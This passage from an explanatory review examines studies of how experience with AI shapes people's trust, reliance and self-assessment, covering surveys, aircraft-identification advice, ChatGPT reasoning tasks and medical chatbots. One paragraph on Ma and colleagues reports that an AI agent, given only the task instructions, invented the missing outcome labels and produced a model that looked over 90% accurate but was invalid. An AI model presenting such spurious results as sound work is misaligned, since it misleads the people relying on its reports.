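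PYMNTS interprets this as growing trust. It suggests that people begin with product recommendations because a bad computer mouse costs only a few dollars, then move on to money and health once they have confidence in the technology and in their own ability to use it. But "essential" is an odd measure of trust, because someone who asks a chatbot about everything from pensions to recipes may still use it to choose a mouse without considering that use essential. The lower figure for product discovery doesn't show that experienced users reject more product recommendations, or even that they ask for fewer.

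The reliability of these percentages also depends on how many newcomers took part, and there may have been few. Among people who use generative AI at work, 61% had used it for at least a year and only 12% had started in the past six months. If a random sample contained 500 experienced users and 100 newcomers, the eight-point gap for product discovery would be about 1.7 times its standard error, which could easily be due to chance. The 18-point gap for finances would be more than four times its standard error. With five times as many people in both groups, both gaps would be hard to attribute to chance. The finding about finances is therefore more reliable than the one about product discovery.

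People who took up generative AI early also differ from those who started this year in ways that have nothing to do with practice. If early adopters are richer or more interested in technology, for example, they may have had more finances to manage and been more willing to let software help from the beginning.

### Does use raise trust, or trust raise use?

The surveys so far questioned each person once, so they can't show whether use changed anyone's trust. Suppose that, before trying a chatbot, 500 people out of 1,000 trust AI and 500 are wary of it. Then 400 of the trusting people and 150 of the wary ones become daily users, and nobody's trust changes. In a survey, 73% of daily users would say they trust AI, compared with 22% of everyone else, and readers could mistake this gap for evidence that daily use builds trust.

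Researchers have explained the correlation between trust and use in both directions. Choudhuri and colleagues assume that trust leads to use, and so does Hu. Oh and colleagues suggest that repeated use may adjust trust, as people see the models fail. All three could be right, since trust and use affect each other in Lee and See's loop, but a correlation can't show how much each direction contributes.

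Statistical models that include many causal links between the variables do not establish what causes what. In Hu's preferred model, trust in ChatGPT leads to confidence in one's academic ability, which leads to continued use. Hu also tested a model with trust and confidence in the reverse order. On a common index of fit, where 1 is the best score, the preferred model scored .987 and the reversed one .984, a difference that researchers usually treat as negligible. Hu adds that a third factor, such as general optimism about technology, could produce all of these correlations.

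There is some evidence that personality affects who becomes a heavy user. In the survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers used AI more, even after controlling for their trust in it. People who tolerate risk may also be less careful about checking answers, regardless of their experience with AI. Choudhuri and colleagues describe a possible "cognitive debt cycle", in which routine use weakens students' habits of thought and makes them more dependent on AI. Their data are equally consistent with the explanation that students who already disliked effortful thinking were drawn to AI.

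Much of the research on unhealthy AI use is limited by its methods and samples. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of addiction to, dependence on and over-reliance on AI. Almost all used questionnaires, most surveyed people only once, and 20 studied college or university students.

### Following the same people

Surveying the same people repeatedly avoids part of this problem, because each person's answers can be compared with their earlier ones. *From Creepiness to Delegation*, by Ehrhardt, describes a survey of this kind run in the United States by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a German research institute. The first wave had 1,007 participants in late 2024, and five more waves followed about two months apart. Participants reported how useful and how creepy they found their favourite AI, how much they trusted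 it, and what they would let AI decide or do for them.

Ehrhardt tested whether people who find the AI more useful than they usually do trust it more in the next wave, and whether a rise in their trust comes before a rise in delegation. Comparing people with their own average removes the effect of stable personality traits, such as a tendency to trust everything, but not the effect of events that change trust and use together, such as a new job in which everyone uses AI.

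The first wave repeated the usual finding from one-off surveys. In Luther and Kimmerle's *Handing over the Pen?*, participants chose how much AI help they would want with eight personal and professional writing tasks. Those who saw AI as more trustworthy or more humanlike were willing to hand over more of the work, but those who saw it as more intelligent were not.

People then seem to have become less willing over time to delegate tasks to AI and to disclose information to it. This finding comes from an abstract from WRKdefined, a podcast network, summarising a six-wave, ten-month study of more than 1,000 US participants, almost certainly the same panel. Willingness to delegate personal writing fell markedly, while willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable. The abstract is a second-hand summary without effect sizes, so it shows the direction of the change but not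 how large it was.

The decline fits poorly with the idea that people delegate more to AI as they get used to it. The abstract attributes the decline to calibration, meaning that people learned what AI is good for. That may be true, but the summary doesn't show that AI did badly at the tasks people stopped wanting to delegate. Someone may no longer want a chatbot to write their sister's birthday message because they think they should write it themselves, even if they think the chatbot writes good ones.

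While participants gained experience between late 2024 and mid-2025, companies also released new models and the news was full of stories about AI. These events might have changed participants' minds even if they hadn't used AI at all. Researchers could check this by recruiting a new group halfway through the study. If newcomers in mid-2025 were as reluctant as people who had been in the study since 2024, outside events would be a more likely cause than experience with AI.

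### The people who leave

By the sixth wave, 434 of the 1,007 participants remained. When more than half the sample drops out, the average can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 500 people start with a willingness of 4 on a five-point scale and 507 start at 2, averaging 2.99. If 300 of the first group and 134 of the second stay to the end, the average rises to 3.38.

In this example, drop-out creates a rise because the reluctant people leave. If that also happened in the US panel, the real decline was steeper than reported. If enthusiasts left instead, drop-out could account for some or all of the reported decline. Payment may have kept some of the less interested people from leaving. According to IWM's *AI Trends Wave6 Survey*, the pay increased with each wave, and anyone who completed all six received a ten-dollar bonus.

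Researchers can check for this problem by comparing the first answers of people who left with those of people who stayed. In *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects of AI Dependence*, 1,108 of 1,212 employees were still taking part after a year, and those who left after the first survey had started out no more or less dependent on AI than those who completed all three. But comparing first answers can miss people who leave because of something that happens later. For example, someone who starts with average trust might have a terrible experience in the third month and ignore every later invitation.

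One-off surveys also lose people, though less visibly, because a survey of current users leaves out anyone who gave up on chatbots after early mistakes. In *Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia*, a UK survey of older adults, some people who had stopped using generative AI or disliked it gave doubts about its accuracy as a reason. Hu's survey was open to students who had tried ChatGPT and given it up, but they had little reason to answer a questionnaire about it. The longer a group has been using AI, the more time its disappointed members have had to leave, so long-time users could appear more trusting than newcomers even if experience lowered most people's trust.

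New respondents can also distort the results. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a campus of the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany three times over about six months. Some people left between waves and others joined.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Used AI daily | 52% | 64% | 96% |
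| Perceived reliability (1–8) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Perceived data safety (1–8) | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 |

Eight people in the first wave used AI weekly, and nobody did in the third. They may have become daily users or stopped answering. The share of students in the sample also rose from 43% to 61%. Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests. If the first and third waves are treated as separate groups, the rise in perceived reliability is about twice its standard error, which is borderline significant.

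If the figures are right, trust in AI's reliability rose early and then stopped rising, even though daily use jumped between the second and third waves. Meanwhile, people became less sure that their data was safe. A single question about overall trust in AI would have combined these two trends and might have shown no change.

### Answers are not actions

None of these surveys recorded which recommendations people accepted. Reported trust is a poor substitute because it is only weakly related to reliance. Reported use is also imperfect because people have to remember how often they opened a chatbot. AI companies' records of how long each customer has been active don't depend on memory.

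Hümmer and colleagues came closest to measuring performance. In each wave, participants worked on four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation task with several constraints, and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. Accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest problem to 48% on the hardest, where participants' belief that their answer was right exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. Participants were also less sure that they could prove an answer correct than that it was correct.

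Hümmer and colleagues conclude that the difficulty has moved from producing solutions to verifying them. That is plausible, but the 35-point gap may be misleading. Only participants who used ChatGPT on a problem rated their confidence in the solution, while the accuracy figure appears to include everyone who submitted an answer, so the two figures may cover different groups. The researchers also marked participants' submitted answers, not ChatGPT's, so a wrong answer could have come from accepting a wrong recommendation, rejecting a right one or not asking ChatGPT at all.

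## Comparing newcomers and experienced users on the same task

When newcomers and experienced users do the same task with the same kind of advice, researchers can compare how they behave as well as what they say. Only a handful of studies do this, and they define experience in very different ways.

### Identifying aircraft with random advice

The largest comparison, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), did not involve a chatbot. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They first completed five practice rounds and learned whether each answer was right. In the ten real rounds that followed, the aircraft's markings were partly or fully hidden, and participants had seven or ten seconds to answer.

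In most real rounds, participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The study randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong, and whether its source was described as extensively tested or still in training. About one round in nine included no advice.

Horowitz and Kahn expected, partly because of the beginner's bubble, that people who knew nothing about AI would be wary of it, those who knew a little would rely on it too much, and those who knew a lot would rely on it about as much as they should. The researchers scored each participant's AI background and estimated how likely people with different scores were to change their answer after AI advice, holding factors such as age and education constant.

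| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (coding and app use) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

All four measures followed the expected curve. These figures come from the study's 2023 preprint. Horowitz and Kahn published the study in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024.

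Skill at the task mattered about as much as AI background. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

### Who was at the top of the scale

The combined score is a weak measure of how long or how often someone had used AI. Two fifths of it was familiarity, meaning whether people had heard about AI from friends, the news or other sources. Another two fifths came from coding experience and from whether people had used a particular application and thought it contained AI. The last fifth came from two quiz questions so hard that only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both completely right. The 16% figure at the top of the knowledge scale is therefore based on very few people.

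Someone who had heard about AI from every source but never used it could apparently score 0.4 out of 1. The highest scorers were probably mostly programmers, since an office worker who used AI all day but had never written code would miss some of the points.

The fall at the top is also less certain than the table suggests. The model behind the combined score uses log-odds, a scale that statisticians use for probabilities:

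Change in log-odds of switching = 1.289 × score − 1.547 × score²

This curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, but three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so most of them were on the rising side. The curve falls to 16% only at a score of 1, which nobody had. At 0.86, the highest score in the preprint's summary table, the equation gives about 19%, so the curve falls from 25% to 19% within the range of participants' actual scores. The unadjusted averages also support some decline, because switching peaked at middling scores, then fell and levelled off.

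### Changing an answer for better or worse

These percentages count both changes that fixed a mistake and changes that caused one, so they measure reliance but can't show whether people with more AI background had better-calibrated trust.

The advice was also no better than chance, since it was right half the time and there were two possible answers. It disagreed with participants' first answers about half the time, however good those answers were. If people changed their answers only when the advice disagreed, a switching rate of 20% means that they switched in about 40% of disagreements. That is a lot of reliance on such poor advice, even though Horowitz and Kahn describe the people with the least AI background as slightly averse to algorithms. Participants couldn't have known how bad the advice was, especially when the researchers had described the AI as extensively tested.

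Participants did little better than chance on their own, averaging 53% in the practice rounds. If they did equally well in the real rounds, ignoring all advice would have led to an average score of 53%, and following all of it to 50%. How much advice they followed would have made almost no difference to their scores unless they could tell which advice was right.

An appendix to the preprint gives some evidence about this. It reports what share of people's answer changes were from wrong to right. Among people with low practice scores, this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

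Such a rise could be a large improvement in judgement. Suppose two people each disagree with the AI 100 times, and the AI is right in 50 of those cases. The person with little AI background changes 40 answers, 20 for the better and 20 for the worse. The person with a strong AI background changes 38, about 27 for the better and 11 for the worse. They switch at nearly identical rates, but the second person accepts 53% of the right advice instead of 40%, and rejects 77% of the wrong advice instead of 60%.

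The real improvement may have been smaller. If people with more AI background gave more wrong first answers, more of their changes would have been corrections even if made at random. The figure also leaves out the answers people kept, so it can't measure how much good advice they rejected.

### Solving reasoning problems with ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) studied how well people judge their own work with a chatbot. In their first study, 246 adults in the United States solved 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. They had to send at least one message about each problem to ChatGPT, which was running GPT-4o. Afterwards they estimated how many problems they had solved, how many they would have solved alone, and how many ChatGPT would have solved by itself.

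| | Average estimate | Actual average | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants without AI | 11.6 | 9.5 | 2.2 |
| Participants with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT by itself | 17.7 | 13.7 | 4.1 |

The actual average without AI comes from 3,543 people who solved the same problems in an earlier study. ChatGPT raised scores by about three and a half problems, but participants using it scored slightly lower than ChatGPT alone.

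The last row comes closest to measuring trust calibration, and it has the largest error. Before starting, participants expected ChatGPT to solve an average of 16.5 problems by itself, so their trust also seems to have risen during the session. The spread of the answers suggests that a few people gave impossible estimates above 20, but the average also rose in groups with no sign of this. Participants apparently never learned which answers were right, so the rise is consistent with people counting errors they miss as successes. Newer models would probably solve more of these problems, so an estimate of 17 or 18 might now be accurate.

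In their second study, Fernandes and colleagues had 245 people use ChatGPT while 207 worked alone, and offered participants a bonus for accurately estimating their scores. Both groups overestimated by nearly four problems. The ChatGPT users solved 13.3 on average and thought they had solved 17.1, while the others solved 9.7 and thought they had solved 13.6. These results give little support to the claim in Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, that AI causes the overestimation.

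ChatGPT weakened the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which poor performers overestimate themselves most. Fernandes and colleagues modelled this with a "noise" term, which is above 1 when people know little about their own skill. It was 1.53 for people working alone and 1.13 for ChatGPT users, and the second figure is statistically indistinguishable from 1. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have made people equally skilled at the task and equally unaware of how they had done. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, concludes that AI doesn't simply exaggerate the effect.

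### Why AI literacy went with worse self-assessment

Participants also rated their own AI literacy on a questionnaire covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. The table shows how each of these correlated with their results, with the first study before the slash and the second after it.

| Part of AI literacy | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
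| Technical understanding | −.06 / −.04 | .17 / .18 | .21 / .20 |
| Critical appraisal | .06 / .08 | .14 / .21 | .10 / .14 |
| Practical application | .06 / .12 | .10 / .19 | .05 / .09 |

People who claimed more technical understanding thought they had solved more problems, but they didn't actually solve more. The effect was small: in the first study, someone one standard deviation above average in technical understanding overestimated their score by about 4.3 problems, compared with 3.5 for the average participant. Practical application, the part closest to experience, was not clearly related to overestimation.

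Technical understanding may have made no difference to scores because participants had little chance to apply it. About 59% said they relied heavily on ChatGPT, typically pasting in a question and accepting the answer, and knowing how a language model works doesn't improve a copied answer. Another 22%, or 53 people, used ChatGPT to check answers they had worked out themselves, but they probably scored about the same. The preprint lists their average as 10.5, which 53 whole-number scores can't produce. The 13.3 in the next row of the table would fit, so the preprint probably swapped the two rows.

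Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in a quote published by Aalto University that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work with AI. That is plausible, but the questionnaire, like Hu's, relied on self-ratings. Participants also filled it in after the logic problems, so believing they had done well with ChatGPT may have led some to rate their AI skills more highly.

People who overestimate their total score may still be able to tell which of their answers are wrong. To measure this ability, Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in each answer, then calculated how likely a participant was to be more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, and the average was 62% in both studies. In the second study, people who claimed more technical understanding tended to be worse at telling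 right answers from wrong ones, with a correlation of −.21. In the first study the correlation was only −.10, which could be due to chance.

### Medical advice

In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people, mostly in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, rated 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. The researchers classed ten answers as right and five as wrong, without having a clinician check them. Participants rated their trust in the wrong answers about two points lower than in the right ones on a seven-point scale, but 36% thought that one wrong answer, about a headache with disturbed vision, was accurate.

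The 62 people who had never asked a chatbot for medical advice gave trust ratings 0.25 points higher than the 52 who had. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.55.

Even a reliable difference in average trust wouldn't show who had better judgement. The average gap would be 0.25 points if earlier users trusted wrong answers 0.75 points less than everyone else and right answers equally, in which case earlier use would have helped them. It would also be 0.25 if they trusted right answers about 0.38 points less and wrong answers equally, in which case earlier use would have harmed them. Denecke and Gabarron could have distinguished these cases by testing whether accuracy affected earlier users' trust more than other people's, but their statistical model doesn't include this comparison.

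Professional knowledge doesn't guarantee good use of advice either. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. According to the lab's summary, the simulated system was nearly twice as accurate as clinicians working alone, yet its recommendations didn't improve their choices. The clinicians must have rejected a lot of good advice. The results also suggest that wrong recommendations may have made some of their choices worse, and that explanations weren't enough to prevent over-reliance.

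### Early ChatGPT users

The most direct claim that experience helps comes from Kaur's (2023) master's thesis, *The Impact of ChatGPT on Reliance on AI Advice*. Its two studies suggest that people with experience of ChatGPT rely on it more appropriately and make better decisions as a result. Seeing ChatGPT make a mistake lowered people's trust in it and led them to check its information more. However, they still found it easier to spot another person's mistakes than ChatGPT's.

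This fits the theory that people learn from errors they see. But Kaur submitted the thesis in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, so even the most experienced users had little practice by today's standards.

### Subject experts working with an AI agent

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company work with an AI agent. Each had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions warned that the data didn't show who had actually left. Pilot tests had shown that an agent given only the instructions would invent this information from certain variables, then use the same variables to predict it. The resulting model would appear over 90% accurate but would not show who was likely to leave.

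The researchers classed eight participants as experts in data science and twelve as novices.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of their finished work | 51% | 22% |
| Validity of the analysis | 59% | 50% |
| Models containing the built-in error | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Novices' work was about 15 percentage points more complete than experts'. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned what the agent had done, while novices more often pasted in the instructions and looked over the result.

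Closer scrutiny didn't clearly lead experts to reject more errors, though. If one fewer novice had made the built-in error, the two groups' error rates would have been identical. None of the 11 people whose models contained the error noticed it. The experts also differed greatly in how closely they checked the agent's work. Four reviewed it critically, but three others gave it only a quick look. One of these three, a data scientist with more than ten years in the role, said, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code." He handed the work to several agents and ran out of time to review it.

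His remark suggests habit, but the study can't separate the effect of experience with AI from that of subject knowledge. A quarter of the questions behind the expertise score were about how often people did data-science tasks with AI. Experts also tended to trust AI agents more (a correlation of .51). People who trusted agents more were more confident in their finished work, but their work was no better.

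Novices also overstated how involved they would be, by about one level on a five-level scale from leaving everything to the agent to doing everything oneself. The experts' predictions were about right on average. If newcomers to AI also overstate how carefully they check its work, surveys that ask about checking will make them look more careful than they are.

### Do the results conflict?

In the aircraft study, people with the most AI background relied on AI less than people with a moderate amount. In the ChatGPT study, people who claimed the most AI knowledge overestimated themselves more. The first result concerns reliance and the second concerns self-assessment, so they don't necessarily conflict.

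| Study | How participants differed | Outcome | Does it show how well people told right advice from wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Hearing about AI, coding, app use and quiz results | Changing an answer | Partly, in the appendix |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Self-rated AI literacy | Estimate of own score | Indirectly, through confidence in each answer |
| Denecke and Gabarron | Earlier use of chatbots for medical advice | Trust rating | Not for earlier users and others separately |
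| Kaur | Experience with ChatGPT | Appropriate reliance | Yes |
| Ma and colleagues | Data-science expertise, including work done with AI | Quality and understanding of the work | For one built-in error, among 15 people |

A person could fit both patterns by rejecting a lot of AI advice and then overestimating how well they had done. As with the beginner's bubble, overconfidence could make people rely on AI too little or too much. Koch cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence followed too little AI advice. Participants in the ChatGPT study thought ChatGPT was much better than they were, so their overconfidence may have led them to follow too much of its advice.

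The studies also differ in whether they could detect a curved relationship. Fernandes and colleagues calculated correlations, which measure how closely two things follow a straight line. If overestimation rose among people with moderate AI literacy and then fell among the most literate, a correlation might not show it. Denecke and Gabarron had only two groups, so someone who had asked a chatbot a single health question was grouped with someone who asked every day.

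### Other differences between the groups

Participants' level of experience was not assigned in the aircraft, ChatGPT and medical-chatbot comparisons, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In the aircraft study, for example, people who clicked through without reading may have had low AI background scores and rarely changed their answers. If 25 of every 100 people at the bottom of the scale clicked through and never changed an answer, the other 75 would have changed theirs about 27% of the time to produce the average of 20%. That is higher than the 25% at the peak, so the curve's rise could come from inattention instead of wariness about AI.

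People at the top of the scale may have changed fewer answers because they were better at identifying aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. Someone who was guessing would get at least four of the five right about 19% of the time.

A general tendency to rate oneself highly could explain why people in the ChatGPT study who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores. Researchers could test this by checking whether such people also overestimate their scores when they work without AI. The second study had a group that worked without AI, but Fernandes and colleagues report that they did not give that group the AI literacy questionnaire.

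## Experiments in which people gain experience of an AI adviser

Some researchers create the experience themselves, because groups that already differ in experience are hard to compare. They introduce all participants to an unfamiliar AI adviser and track how trust and reliance change as the advice comes in. They can also randomly assign participants to receive good or bad advice, so that any later difference in trust must come from the advice or from chance. However, this experience is brief, often a few dozen pieces of advice at most.

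What people can learn from practice depends on whether they find out about the AI's errors. In some experiments they see the right answer after every decision. In others they could find the errors with some effort, for example by comparing the AI's text with its source. In still others they never find out about the errors.

### When every error is revealed

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 US adults the same simulated AI assistant for three tasks. It was right 30% of the time when judging whether sentences were grammatical, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted these rates, so they aren't estimates of how well real chatbots do. Participants did ten rounds of each task, with the tasks in random order. In each round they either answered themselves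 or let the AI answer for them, and then saw the right answer next to the AI's. They also estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

Participants learned from this feedback, but slowly. To work out how fast they should have learned, the researchers asked them before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer turned out to be right, and if it turned out to be wrong. Someone who starts at 60% and expects to move to 67% after a right answer or 50% after a wrong one is treating their starting belief as if it came from five earlier answers, three of them right. Adding each new answer to that count gives the change they should make. If the first answer is wrong, the count becomes three right out of six, so they should go down 10 percentage points, to 50%. Participants' actual changes were only about half as large, so this person would have gone down to about 55%.

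Biswas and colleagues interpret this as under-reaction to evidence. They may be right, but they judge reactions against participants' answers to hypothetical questions, and people may overestimate how strongly they would react to a mistake. Fewer than half of the 7,200 rounds passed the strictest checks on those answers, although looser checks gave nearly the same result.

Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher a participant's estimate was at the end of one task, their starting estimate on the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Two people who finished the grammar task with estimates of 90% and 30% would start the trip-planning task with estimates 18 to 26 points apart.

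Some of this carry-over may reflect personality, since people with more general trust in automation gave higher starting estimates on every task. But when Biswas and colleagues left participants' own estimates out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate. Personality can't explain this link, because task order was random. People apparently formed a partly general impression of the assistant, so they did not fully develop the function-by-function trust that Lee and See describe.

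The researchers count any carry-over from one task to the other as irrational, which seems too strict. Someone who knows that the same assistant does both tasks has some reason to expect that if it is bad at grammar, it will be bad at travel planning too. The problem is that people are slow to correct this impression when it is wrong.

Participants let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate and less often when they felt confident in themselves. Rating the AI's accuracy 10 points higher raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and self-confidence 10 points higher lowered them by about 14%. Biswas and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the AI matter most, but these estimates are too close to support that ranking. Since participants apparently chose before seeing the AI's answer, the experiment can't show whether practice made them better at spotting a particular wrong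 answer.

### Thirty rounds of credit ratings

Reliance rose gradually in a longer series of decisions. In *The Confidence Equation* (Journal of Management Studies), Kyootai Lee, Wooje Cho and colleagues summarise six studies in which people estimated companies' credit ratings. Participants made 30 estimates over three sessions. Each time, they gave a first estimate, saw the AI's and could then revise their own. They also got feedback on their own accuracy and the AI's. A "neutral" version of the AI worked purely from data, while another had learned from the user's own pattern of estimates.

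Over the sessions, participants' first estimates moved closer to the AI's, they relied more on its advice, and their accuracy improved. They never deferred to it completely, and most final answers fell between their own first estimate and the AI's. People gave their own first estimate slightly more weight when the adviser was human. Full-time employees behaved much like the other participants.

Weight of advice, the usual measure of reliance, misses part of this change. Suppose the AI suggests a score of 70. In an early round, someone guesses 50 and then moves to 55, a quarter of the way to the AI's score, so their weight of advice is 0.25. In a late round, they guess 62 and move to 64, which is also 0.25. The measure is the same in both rounds, even though their final answer is 15 points from the AI's in the early round and only 6 in the late one.

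The shift in first estimates doesn't prove that people were learning from the AI. Feedback would have pulled their guesses towards the true ratings, and a good AI's estimates are also close to those ratings, so participants' guesses would have moved closer to the AI's even if they had ignored its advice. A group that practised with feedback but no AI would have distinguished these explanations, but the summary doesn't mention one.

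Participants who moved further towards the AI's advice made smaller errors, so the increase in reliance was probably beneficial here. With a worse AI, the same increase would have been over-reliance.

The summary gives no figures for how reliance differed between the neutral AI and the one that resembled the user. They would be useful because an AI that learns a user's habits may also learn the user's mistakes, in which case its agreement would be poor evidence that an estimate is right.

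In some rounds, participants also saw the company's rating from the previous year. They followed the AI's suggestion much more often when it was close to that rating, and relied on their own judgement when the two conflicted. This is a sensible way to detect bad advice if last year's rating is a decent guide to this year's.

### What one known mistake does to trust

An experiment by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, isolated the effect of a single revealed error. In *Users do not trust recommendations from a large language model more than AI-sourced snippets* (2024), 199 people in the United States answered three obscure general-knowledge questions with advice from an "AI-assistant". The advice came either from ChatGPT or from the excerpts that Google shows above its search results, and participants didn't know which. The first piece of advice was right for everyone. The second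 was right for a random half of participants and wrong for the rest, and everyone then learned whether theirs had been right.

On the third question, people who had just seen the assistant make a mistake rated their trust at 4.20 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.66 for those who had not. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, which is modest given that one of the assistant's two answers so far had been wrong.

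The drop was similar for ChatGPT's text and Google's excerpts. But each combination of source and accuracy had only about 50 participants, so the margin of error on that comparison is roughly 0.75 points, larger than the drop itself. The result also doesn't show that people forgive chatbots and search engines equally, because participants didn't know which one they were reading. At most, it suggests that a chatbot's writing style doesn't make the drop smaller when the chatbot makes a mistake.

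Trust also fell between the first and second questions, even though everyone had just learned that the assistant's first answer was right. Perhaps the second answer looked less convincing, or people grew warier with each question. Either way, a fall in trust over a session isn't always a response to errors.

### When people could find the errors with effort

In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) studied learned dependency, which they define as habitual reliance on AI that develops through repeated use and often replaces independent thinking. Their two randomised experiments involved 338 students, nearly all in business or economics, and 563 online workers.

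Participants read a hospital's instructions for a patient going home, side by side with a version written by GPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the participants, the researchers had put false medical details into the GPT-4o version, in three places for the students and six for the online workers. Participants could find the errors by comparing the two texts closely. They then rated their trust on a five-point scale.

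The researchers measured dependency, meaning how much people habitually relied on generative AI, with a questionnaire of six items for the students and 17 for the online workers. They randomized only the accuracy of the text and the use of bold type. The experiments therefore show that false details lowered trust, but they can't show that dependency had any effect.

The table gives the estimated change in trust for each extra point of dependency, calculated from the published coefficients.

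| | Inaccurate text | Accurate text |
|---|---|---|
| Students | +0.28 | −0.12 |
| Online workers | +0.82 | +0.36 |

In both groups, more dependent people trusted the inaccurate text more. Trust in the accurate text increased much less with dependency, or not at all, so more dependent people distinguished less between the two. Online workers of average dependency trusted the accurate text only 0.20 points more than the inaccurate one, and the difference disappeared among those about half a point higher on the dependency scale.

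This pattern is consistent with the habit account, in which people stop checking, but it could also arise because some people agree with almost any statement in a questionnaire. They would score high on both dependency and trust whatever text they had read, even if AI use had no effect. Hardly anyone chose the same answer for every statement, but a milder tendency to agree would be enough to produce the pattern.

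The trust questions add to this problem. Two of the four that the online workers answered, "I trust AI tools" and "AI tools are trustworthy", concern AI in general more than the text on the screen. That may be why false details affected this group's answers so little, even though there were twice as many of them. Among the students, answers about trust and dependency were so closely correlated (.70) that Ahmed and colleagues could not show that they were measuring two different things.

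The researchers also put key passages in bold, including any false details. The bolding made no detectable difference, even among highly dependent people. Bold type shows people where to look, but they still have to compare the passage with the original.

### When nobody reveals the errors

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan four events, including a camping trip and an office recruitment event. In the first study, 200 participants could request a plan written by GPT-4. The researchers had secretly deleted a key step from each GPT-4 plan, and participants received no feedback on the plans they wrote themselves.

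They requested advice for 81% of the events. The table compares the plans that people wrote with and without it.

| | Advice requested | Advice declined |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plans | 644 | 151 |
| More than 80% similar to the AI's text | 53% | 5% |
| Steps of a model answer covered | 55% | 27% |
| Included the deleted step | 15% | 30% |

People who took the advice wrote fuller plans but were half as likely to include the step it left out. An omission is harder to notice than a false statement because nothing on the page looks wrong. People can find it only by thinking through the event themselves, which is the work the advice saves them.

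The comparison has weaknesses. Participants chose whether to ask, and those who declined tended to be more confident planners, so some may have already known the missing step. GPT-4 also scored the plans, and it may have given higher scores to plans that borrowed its wording.

In the second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI advice or not. Seeing the advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and their own planning. This is the clearest evidence in this group of experiments that exposure to AI advice can raise trust when people don't learn about its faults. It fits the counting example, in which missed errors look like successes.

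Random assignment showed that AI advice increases self-confidence. The researchers might have concluded from the first study alone that it holds self-confidence back, because self-confidence rose more in that study among people who declined advice.

People's growing confidence in the AI may have been justified, since its plans were detailed and helped them cover more steps. Their increased self-confidence is harder to justify, because among people who took the advice in the first study, those more confident in their own planning went on to write slightly less complete plans.

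In the first study, participants who used generative AI more often were no more likely to ask for advice, but when they did, their plans followed it slightly more closely (a correlation of .16). Colombatto and colleagues don't report whether these more frequent users also missed the deleted step more often.

### Which condition is closest to daily use?

Some everyday uses resemble the experiments with full feedback. Biswas and colleagues point out that users can run code and check facts against citations. Running code is close to automatic, but checking citations takes effort, so it is more like the hospital-instructions experiments.

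Most chatbot advice probably falls between those experiments and the event-planning ones. The evidence that would expose an error usually exists, but the chatbot doesn't show it next to the answer as Ahmed and colleagues did. Users have to suspect a problem, find a source and read it. If many people can't tell a true text from a false one even with the original beside it, a source they have to search for will help fewer of them.

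People who follow recommendations of products or films get almost no feedback on the options they missed. Someone who buys the laptop that a chatbot suggests will find out if the battery is poor, but is unlikely to learn that the chatbot left out a better model at the same price. Such an omission is the same kind of error as the deleted planning step, and a user can make hundreds of satisfactory purchases without discovering one.

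The experiments with full feedback are therefore a poor guide to how years of ordinary use affect trust, because people would get less feedback in ordinary use. The experiments show that people can learn how accurate an AI is when they are told whether each answer is correct, but that even then they learn slowly.

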